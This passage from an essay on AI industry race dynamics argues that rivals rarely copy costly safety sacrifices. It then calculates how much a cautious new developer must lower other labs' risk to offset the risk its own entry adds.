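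Rivals have mostly copied practices that require little sacrifice. There is no comparable record of one company giving up months of progress and the others following. Some companies have also loosened their safety policies with competitors in mind.

A cautious newcomer reduces the total danger only if it lowers its rivals' risk by more than the risk it adds. In the earlier example of independent risks, four developers with a 5 percent risk each pose a total risk of 18.5 percent. A fifth developer with a risk of only 2 percent raises the total to 20.2 percent. To bring it back to 18.5 percent, the newcomer must get each of the others to cut its risk from 5 to about 4.5 percent. If it influences only one of them, that developer must cut its risk from 5 to about 3 percent. If the newcomer's arrival also made the others hurry, it would have to offset that added risk too.
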